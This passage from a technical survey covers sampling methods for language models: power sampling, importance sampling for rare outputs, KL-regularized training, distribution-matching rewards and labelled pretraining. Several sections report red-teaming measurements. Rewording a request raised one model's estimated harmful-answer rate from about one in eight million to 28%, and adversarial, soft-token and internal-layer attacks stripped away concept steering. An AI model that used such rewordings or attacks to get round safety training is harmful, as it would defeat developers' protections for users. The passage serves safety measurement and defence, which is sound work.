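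It is also doubtful that power samplers reach their target. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, ran *Power-SMC*'s algorithm with 64 partial texts. The effective sample size fell to about eight within 64 tokens of each resampling, and the finished texts came from only six openings. A sampler that reached p(x)^α would produce likelier texts as α rose, but the likelihood of these texts hardly changed.

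When the proposal uses temperature 1/α, the weights collapse because each token multiplies them by Σ p(v)^α, summed over every token v in the vocabulary. At α = 4, this sum is about 0.66 if one token has a probability of 0.9 and another has the rest, but 0.001 if ten tokens are equally likely. A single choice among many similarly likely tokens can therefore leave a partial text with almost no weight. A good look-ahead function would help. According to *The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds* (2026), the missing quantity is the total p(x)^α of all the continuations still available. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) estimates this total from sample continuations, but Talwar and colleagues argue that the single most likely continuation dominates the estimate.

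Talwar and colleagues then tried keeping only the most likely texts. Every 64 tokens, they kept the four most likely of 16 partial texts and copied them. On the base Qwen2.5-7B, this scored 70.0% on maths, against 70.6% for *Power-SMC*'s algorithm and 63.1% for a low temperature alone. They also trained models to produce texts directly with probability proportional to p(x)^α. The base model collapsed into very short answers, because each added token lowers a text's probability. The tuned Qwen2.5-7B improved slightly on maths and by about five points on science questions, while the tuned Phi-3.5-mini did worse on maths than with the approximate sampler. Higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a sampler is drawing from its stated target distribution.

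Even exact power sampling could make a majority vote among several answers less accurate. In the example with four solutions, suppose the most likely solution is wrong and the other three are different routes to the right answer. Ordinary samples give the right answer 60% of the time, so a vote among many samples would usually succeed. At α = 4, the share of right answers falls to 16%. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) compared votes among eight samples for three models on three benchmarks. Power sampling lowered the score in seven of the nine combinations, by up to 18.5 points. In one setting they examined closely, correct texts became more common, but the most common wrong answer gained even more.

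They also found that the same α affects some problems much more than others. Setting α = 4 multiplies the odds between two texts by 20 if their log-probabilities differ by one nat, and by more than three million if they differ by five. Weighting each problem's samples by likelihood rank, with a limit on the top ranks, reversed the losses.

### Estimating how rare an output is

Weights can also measure a rare output without producing it from the original model. Let h(x) be 1 if a text shows the behaviour in question and 0 otherwise. The estimate of its original probability from k proposal draws is

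(1/k) · Σ h(x) · p(x) / q(x)

In the four-output example, about 35 of 100 prompted draws are D, each with a weight of 0.057, so the estimated probability of D is 0.02, which is correct. A hundred unprompted draws would contain two D's on average, but often none or four. Matching the precision of the prompted estimate would take about 2,600 unprompted draws.

Angell and colleagues applied this estimator to harmful answers from five instruction-tuned models. For four of the models, the most likely answer was harmful for fewer than 2% of 313 harmful requests. With 10,000 samples per request, the same four gave at least one harmful answer to between 18% and 74% of the requests. These shares depend heavily on the judge model that classified the answers. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave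 a harmful one.

The proposal distribution was a steered version of each model that misbehaves more often. The weighted estimates generally agreed with brute-force estimates and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Five hundred draws were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary draws would contain no example 95% of the time. The method needs access to the model's weights, and both kinds of estimate rely on the same judge, so their agreement doesn't rule out errors by the judge.

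Estimates that take little compute made it practical to test how wording affects rare outputs. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways that kept its meaning. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%. Brute-force sampling can't confirm the lower figure, because 10,000 draws are too few to measure such a small probability. Many other rewrites also changed the estimates by several orders of magnitude, so a user can greatly reweight a model's rare outputs by accident.

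A developer also needs to know the risk of requests nobody has tested. If 99.9% of requests have a risk below some threshold, the chance that 1,000 independent requests all fall below it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded requests to estimate the share below a given threshold, and from this they reliably predicted the highest risk among the other 70%.

Importance sampling also did best in the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, ahead of methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolate. The paper estimated how often random inputs would make tiny models produce a chosen token. The randomness came only from the inputs, because the models always wrote their most likely token. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. But importance sampling needs at least one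 example of the rare event. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, although treating the hash as random would give a good estimate of the probability.

A method from May 2026 extrapolates from a second model instead of weighting samples. It blends the logits of the tuned Qwen3-4B with those of a version that refuses less, and measures how often each blend complies with a harmful request. Below 50% compliance, the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as the blend approaches the tuned model, so extending the line gives an estimate of the tuned model's rate. The researchers predicted which requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries, among those it had refused 100 times in a row. The method matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer samples, and it did better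 than importance sampling. This test measures how well the method separates two groups of requests, which is easier than estimating each rate accurately.

A commenter objected that the two models may use different words when they misbehave. Suppose the original model calls a user a "numbskull" once in a million answers and a "buffoon" once in 100,000, while the altered model often says "numbskull" and almost never "buffoon". As the blend moves towards the altered model, only "numbskull" becomes more common. Extrapolating the line back to the original model then gives a rate of one insult in a million, when the true rate is eleven times higher. Importance sampling from the altered model would usually give the same underestimate, because the sample would almost never contain a "buffoon", which would have an enormous weight.

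## Training the distribution into the model

Weighting corrects a prompt's errors, but the user has to repeat the correction for every batch of samples. Training avoids this repeated work by changing the network's weights so that ordinary sampling comes closer to the target. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes outputs, a program scores them, and each update makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

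### What the KL penalty aims at

Training that only maximizes average reward does nothing to preserve a model's distribution. Korbak and colleagues point out that the best possible model under this objective puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. In the four-output example, suppose C and D earn a reward of 1 and A and B earn 0. A model that always writes C then scores as well as one that writes only C and D at their original 4:1 odds. A more accurate reward or a more thorough search for good outputs wouldn't change this.

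Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model p. A trained model q gets the score

J(q) = Σ q(x) · r(x) − β · Σ q(x) · log(q(x)/p(x))

The second sum is KL(q‖p). To find the best q, write r(x) as β · log exp(r(x)/β) and merge the two sums:

J(q) = −β · Σ q(x) · log[ q(x) / (p(x) · exp(r(x)/β)) ]

The denominator is the exponential tilt before rescaling, or Z · p_β(x). Taking Z out of the logarithm gives

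J(q) = β · log Z − β · KL(q‖p_β)

This is the identity from the first section, so the tilt is the unique optimum. The table gives a numerical check for the four-output example with β = 0.25.

| Model | Average reward | KL from the original | Score J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Always C | 1.00 | 2.53 | 0.37 |
| Conditioned on C or D | 1.00 | 2.30 | 0.42 |
| Tilted | 0.86 | 1.58 | 0.46 |

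Korbak and colleagues interpret this result as Bayesian inference, with the original model as the prior, the reward as evidence and the tilt as the posterior. On this view, training can go wrong because the developer chose the wrong target or because training failed to reach the right one. They acknowledge that the Bayesian view doesn't yet explain why, in earlier experiments, average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model.

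A developer who knows the target distribution can also work backwards to a reward that produces it. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) does this for a mixture of two bell curves, rewarding outputs that the original model under-produces and penalizing those it over-produces. The same method works for a choice between two answers. If a model answers A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time, and the user wants a 70/30 split, then at β = 1 a reward of log(0.70/0.99) ≈ −0.35 for A and log(0.30/0.01) ≈ 3.40 for B makes the tilted distribution exactly 70/30.

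### Why training may miss the tilt

The proof lets q be any distribution, but a network can represent only some distributions, and Korbak and colleagues note that the target may not be one of them. Dymetman explains why this leads to collapse when β is small. Suppose a network can't match the conditioned target and can only produce one of two approximations. The first writes C or D 98% of the time, in the right 4:1 ratio. The second writes C 99% of the time and never writes D. The second has 0.01 more reward but is 0.28 nats further from the original model, so it scores higher when 0.28β is less than 0.01, or β is below about 0.035. A developer who lowers β to get closer to exact conditioning may therefore end up with a model that never writes D.

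The direction of the divergence matters too. KL(q‖p) averages over texts that the trained model writes, so it only mildly penalizes the model for dropping a kind of text. The reverse, KL(p‖q), averages over the original model's texts, so it grows large when the trained model has stopped producing some of them. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both during training. Raising β made KL(q‖p), which the training was penalizing, fall quickly, while KL(p‖q) fell much more slowly.

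GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings, such as a weak penalty and equal rewards for all correct answers, specify a target distribution that is already concentrated on a few answers. Under the tilt formula, equal rewards preserve the original odds, so a correct answer that the original model almost never gives remains rare. When β is small, even a slight difference in rewards concentrates the target much more. If C earned 1.0 and D earned 0.9, then at β = 0.01 the odds of C to D would rise from 4:1 to about 88,000:1, and a model trained to this optimum would almost always write C.

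*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the use of average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the model's probability of producing that outcome. An outcome with twice the reward should then become about twice as likely, instead of displacing the others.

### Rewarding what the model under-produces

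An ordinary reward scores one answer at a time. That doesn't suit a request for a 70/30 split between A and B, because a single A is neither right nor wrong. Arabi and colleagues found a way to reward individual answers for a property that only a group of answers can have.

The training used a common algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, here 64, and each answer receives a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

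The most obvious reward, the negative total variation distance (TV) between the whole group and the target, teaches the model nothing because every answer in the group receives the same number. The model learns from how each reward differs from the group's average, and if all 64 rewards are −0.24, every difference is zero. The researchers then split 256 answers into four groups of 64 and compared the groups' scores. This gave a poor signal, because a useful B received a low reward if its group had too many A's. On most training targets, the median TV started and ended at 0.55.

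Their solution gives an answer x the reward

2 · (q(x) − frequency of x among the other samples)

where q(x) is the target probability. Suppose the target is 70/30 and the group contains 60 A's and 4 B's. For each A, 59 of the other 63 answers are also A, so its reward is 2 · (0.70 − 0.94), or −0.47. For each B, 3 of the other 63 are B, and its reward is 0.50. After the average is subtracted, each A has −0.06 and each B has 0.92, so the update makes B more likely. When the model already answers in the right proportions, the rewards average out to about zero.

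Counting the answer being scored would push the model towards fewer distinct answers, so it is left out. Arabi and colleagues prove that, before the average is subtracted, the expected update follows the steepest descent of Σ (p(x) − q(x))², the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the target's. Subtracting the average adds a small bias towards repetition. For groups of 64 and a model that can assign any probabilities, this bias moves the optimum by at most 0.016 in TV.

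The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, for about one hour on one GPU. Before training, the model gave heads a probability of 0.678 when asked to flip a coin with a 0.005 chance of heads. After training, it gave heads a probability of 0.041. The total variation distance from the target distribution fell from 0.673 to 0.036, but heads was still about eight times too likely.

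They also tested 100 targets from five families of distributions that the training hadn't included, such as the highest of several dice. The table gives excess TV, which is the measured TV minus the TV a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws. MMLU tests knowledge and IFEval tests instruction-following.

| Method | Median excess TV | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
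| Verbalized sampling | 0.518 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Reward for under-produced answers | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

Supervised training moves the model's probability for each possible answer directly towards the stated probability. It fitted the training targets better than the new reward did, with an excess TV of 0.053 against 0.101, but the model lost much of its general ability. Arabi and colleagues caution that part of this loss comes from their supervised training setup, which had no KL penalty and a learning rate five times as high. Earlier work that trained more lightly reported little damage.

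An excess TV of 0.376 is still a large error, and it isn't clear how much of the improvement on new families comes from reading the prompt. Training on a single target, repeated many times, reduced the error on the new families by 33%, nearly as much as the main run's 36%. That model ignored the stated parameter and did well mainly on families that resembled its target, and it got worse on two others. Rewarding variety alone increased the error, raising the median excess TV on the training targets from 0.477 to 0.663.

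The results were better when there were few possible answers. The researchers trained the same model on prompts that state the colours in an urn or the answers people in some country gave to an opinion question. On new prompts of these kinds, excess TV fell from about 0.3 to 0.04 or less. On an unfamiliar task about book preferences, it fell from 0.48 to 0.15. When the prompt left out the probabilities and the model had to infer them, excess TV fell from 0.31 to 0.11. This training lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.1 points.

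### The limit for rare answers

Low-probability answers are difficult for any reward based on counts, because an answer with a probability of 0.001 appears in only about 6% of groups of 64. Arabi and colleagues tested a reward that records only whether an answer is too rare or too common, not by how much. For a rare answer, one appearance among the other 63 answers counts as too many and none counts as too few, however small the target is. This reward therefore raises the probability of an answer whose target is 0.001 to about 0.011. On targets with many rare answers, training with it ended at a median TV of 0.60, compared with 0.10 for the full reward.

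The full reward avoids that error, but the squared distance it reduces gives little weight to rare answers. If an answer should have a probability of 0.00001 and the model gives it 0.001, the answer is a hundred times too common but adds only about a millionth to the squared distance. The coin example shows the same thing on a larger scale. A low TV after training is therefore weak evidence that the ratios between small probabilities are right.

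The method also needs a list of possible answers with their probabilities, which nobody has for stories or research ideas. Arabi and colleagues suggest extending it to free text by measuring how similar answers are to examples from the target distribution, but they haven't tested this.

### Learning from many samples of one source

When the target distribution exists only as a collection of examples, a model can learn from those examples. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources for *Spectrum Tuning*. Each task has many acceptable outputs, such as one person's survey answers, poems of a given form or draws from a bell curve. Each training text describes a task, then lists many outputs in random order. The model learns to predict only the outputs, using the description and any questions as context.

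The training uses the ordinary loss for next-token prediction, which is smallest on average when the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies. If 70% of the people described in a certain way answer A, the average loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. The model predicts the first output from the description alone, so it has to spread its probability over everything that fits. It can then use the earlier outputs to narrow its predictions for later ones.

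The researchers applied this to the base versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B and compared the resulting models with each family's released base and instruction-tuned models. The table shows averages over the three families on tasks not used in training. The first row gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the others give the number of distinct valid answers in 100 samples.

| Test | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
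|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the target | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |
| Distinct valid answers, description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Distinct valid answers, description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

The base models need examples before they produce many valid answers. The instruction-tuned models can follow a description without examples, but they repeat themselves. After Spectrum Tuning, the models produce many different valid answers from a description alone. The Spectrum-tuned version of Gemma produced 40.5 distinct valid answers per 100, compared with 6.2 for the better of the base and instruction-tuned versions.

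The first row understates the improvement over base models because Sorensen and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of the valid answers to sum to one before comparing them with the target. The divergence therefore measures only the relative odds among valid answers. Base models put only about half of their probability on valid answers, while the Spectrum-tuned models put more than 90% on them. Of the two errors described in the first section, Spectrum Tuning slightly reduced the error in shape and removed most of the leakage.

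The earlier evidence on prompts full of examples came from tuned models. In the same study, Sorensen and colleagues tested how well examples teach models, with and without instruction tuning, something they couldn't have known, such as one person's opinions. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of ability with examples in the prompt, tuning mostly helped or made no difference.

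Models trained with Spectrum Tuning are about as capable as the base models they started from. They generally score below the instruction-tuned versions on standard tests and often fail to follow precise requests such as "In five words".

### Keeping the base model's variety

Ordinary post-training damages random sampling partly because its training data is narrow. If the example stories are mostly about young girls in small villages, a model learns to write good stories but also to set them in villages. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) separates these two effects.

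Let z stand for what a response is about, such as its topic, setting and characters. Their target is

p(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) · Q(y | x, z)

R is the base model's distribution over subjects, and Q is the tuned model's way of writing about a given subject. This method improves the writing while keeping the weights of concepts fixed, whereas examples in a prompt shift those weights.

It changes every stage of a model's development:

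1. Before pretraining, another language model adds short tags, such as a topic or a location, in front of each passage. The new model learns to predict both the tags and the passage.
2. During instruction tuning, each example answer also carries tags. The model reads them but receives no training on predicting them, so its distribution over tags should stay close to what it learned from ordinary text.
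3. In use, the model first samples a set of tags, such as "LOCATION:Baghdad", and then writes an answer to match.

Springer and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters from scratch. They asked each for many stories and measured the entropy of features such as the setting and the main character's name. At the largest size, entropy was 8.56 for the base model, 6.88 for the ordinarily tuned model and 8.30 for the new one, so the new method closed about 85% of the gap between ordinary tuning and the base model. The new model performed about as well as the ordinarily tuned one, averaging 62.3% against 62.4% on nine tests of reasoning and knowledge, and scoring 36.4% against 35.4% on school maths.

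The method needs tags in both pretraining and inference. Without tags at inference, the largest model's score dropped to 7.01. Starting from a model pretrained without tags gave results close to those of ordinary tuning, so a developer can't add the method after pretraining.

Another experiment compared tuning on stories about 5, 14 and 48 topics. With ordinary tuning, more varied data led to more varied output. The new method weakened this link considerably, and nearly removed it for the persona of the stories.

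High entropy shows that the settings vary, but not that each comes up as often as it did in the base model. Springer and colleagues didn't test the proportions. The method also has only one target, the mix of subjects in the pretraining text. Someone who wants a different mix would have to choose the tags themselves, which the format seems to allow.

### Making rare bad outputs rarer

Some people use reinforcement learning to remove a bad output that the model produces only once in a million answers. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that ordinary training slows as the bad output becomes rarer, because it directly lowers that output's probability only when the model writes it. At a rate of one in 100,000, a hundred thousand samples give about one such correction. Otherwise, the probability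 falls only indirectly, as other outputs become more likely.

Their method, RePULSe, trains a second model to find the bad outputs. Its target is a tilt in the wrong direction,

p(x) · exp(−r(x)/β) / Z

which favours texts that have a low reward but that the main model might still write. The second model serves as the proposal distribution, and importance weights correct its samples towards this target. Each update then does two things. It improves the main model's average reward in the ordinary way, and it lowers the probability of the bad texts that the second model found. As the main model changes, the target changes with it, so the second model keeps looking for whatever failures remain.

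Zhao and colleagues first tested this on DistilGPT2, a small base model that had to continue "This man is a" with up to two tokens. Because the continuations were so short, they could add up the probability of every one on a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary training lowered this total quickly at first, then barely at all. RePULSe kept lowering it and reached a far lower total, with nearly the same average reward.

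The next experiments used two instruction-tuned models, SmolLM-135M-Instruct with answers of up to 20 tokens and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with answers of up to 100. The training used 20,000 prompts, some designed to provoke bad answers. RePULSe needs two sets of samples per update, so with the same number of samples as the other methods, it made half as many updates to the main model. It still gave a better trade-off between average performance and the rate of bad answers, most clearly for SmolLM when that rate was already low. It also seemed to make the models harder to attack, though that test used only ten prompts.

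The evaluations sampled 50,000 answers per training run for the smaller model and 10,000 for the larger, which is too few to measure failures at one in a million. The benefit also depends on having trained the models until further training would help little. With a weaker KL penalty, the models still had much room to improve, and ordinary training with twice as many updates did better.

### Labels in the pretraining data

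Labels in ordinary text are weak evidence, so a developer may prefer to label the training data according to a rule. A later prompt containing the label then conditions the model on that rule.

Suppose one text in 1,000 is excellent, and a classifier labels 90% of the excellent texts and 0.1% of the others. In a million texts, the label appears on 900 excellent ones and 999 others. A model that learned this perfectly would write an excellent text 47% of the time when given the label, compared with 2% for the naturally occurring label in the earlier example. The remaining failures come from the classifier's false labels, which outnumber the correct ones even at a rate of one per 1,000 because excellent texts are so rare. The model also learns what the classifier measures, so Jermyn's warning about unintended conditions still applies.

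*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) traces the method to CTRL, a 2019 model whose developers put codes for a document's source before its text. In 2023 Tomasz Korbak and others applied it to human preferences, marking segments of the pretraining data as good or bad so that a user could ask for good text. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced undesirable output, including under hostile prompts, while the models kept their abilities on other tasks.

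Unlike filtering, labelling keeps the bad text in the training data, so the model still learns about it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) uses labels to steer generation. It inserts copies of a warning tag at random positions in unsafe passages only, with the tags making up 5% of the passages' length. During generation, a search procedure avoids continuations that make the tag likely. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) also favours fine control of this kind over removing a capability outright.

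The label has to be available when the model is used, or the prompt has to make up for its absence. In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that the benefit of training with labels depends on how the information in the prompt relates to the text's hidden properties.

Castillo and colleagues increase the number of labels from the two used in 2023 to 844. They begin with a model trained on a mix of Wikipedia and Reddit text. An ordinary model has to infer the source from the text so far, as it infers a concept from examples. Whoever writes that text therefore controls what the model infers, and a few sentences in the style of Reddit can make the model continue in that style. A model that receives the source as a separate input doesn't need to infer it, so the text can't change which source the model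 imitates.

Their model, Mancelle-3B, has such an input. To make the labels, the researchers took 7,208 features from another model's sparse autoencoder and combined them into 844 groups, each with a description in plain language. During pretraining, a separate part of the network reads the labels for the next stretch of text, and the main part can use the result but not alter it. The researchers also spliced documents together, so that the preceding text was a poor guide to what came next and the model had to rely on the labels. In ordinary use, the model predicts its own labels as it goes, and a user can push them towards a chosen concept with a one-sentence description.

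After instruction tuning, Mancelle-3B expressed requested concepts about as strongly as the tuned models Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B did when prompted, although its answers were worse overall. It was trained on less than 5% as much text. When an automated adversary added text to the request to make the concept disappear, Mancelle-3B kept 88% to 92% of its original score for the concept, while the prompted Qwen kept 26% and SmolLM3 kept 19%.

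Special pretraining doesn't account for all of this robustness. Castillo and colleagues also tuned Pythia-2.8B, an ordinary base model of similar size, on their steered conversations with the instruction in the prompt. It expressed concepts more strongly than Mancelle-3B and kept 85% of its score under the same attack. Under stronger attacks that optimized soft tokens, Pythia kept 33% to 42% of its score, while Mancelle-3B kept at least 81%. Attacks that wrote directly into Mancelle-3B's internal layers removed most of the steering.

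In these tests, a judge model scored how strongly each answer showed the concept. The scores show that the labels work as controls, but nobody has compared the model's output with the conditioned distribution to see whether the labels preserve the relative odds among the answers that fit. Labelling is also computationally demanding. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough text for a single pass would take about half as much computation as pretraining, and they instead reused a small labelled dataset for almost ten passes.
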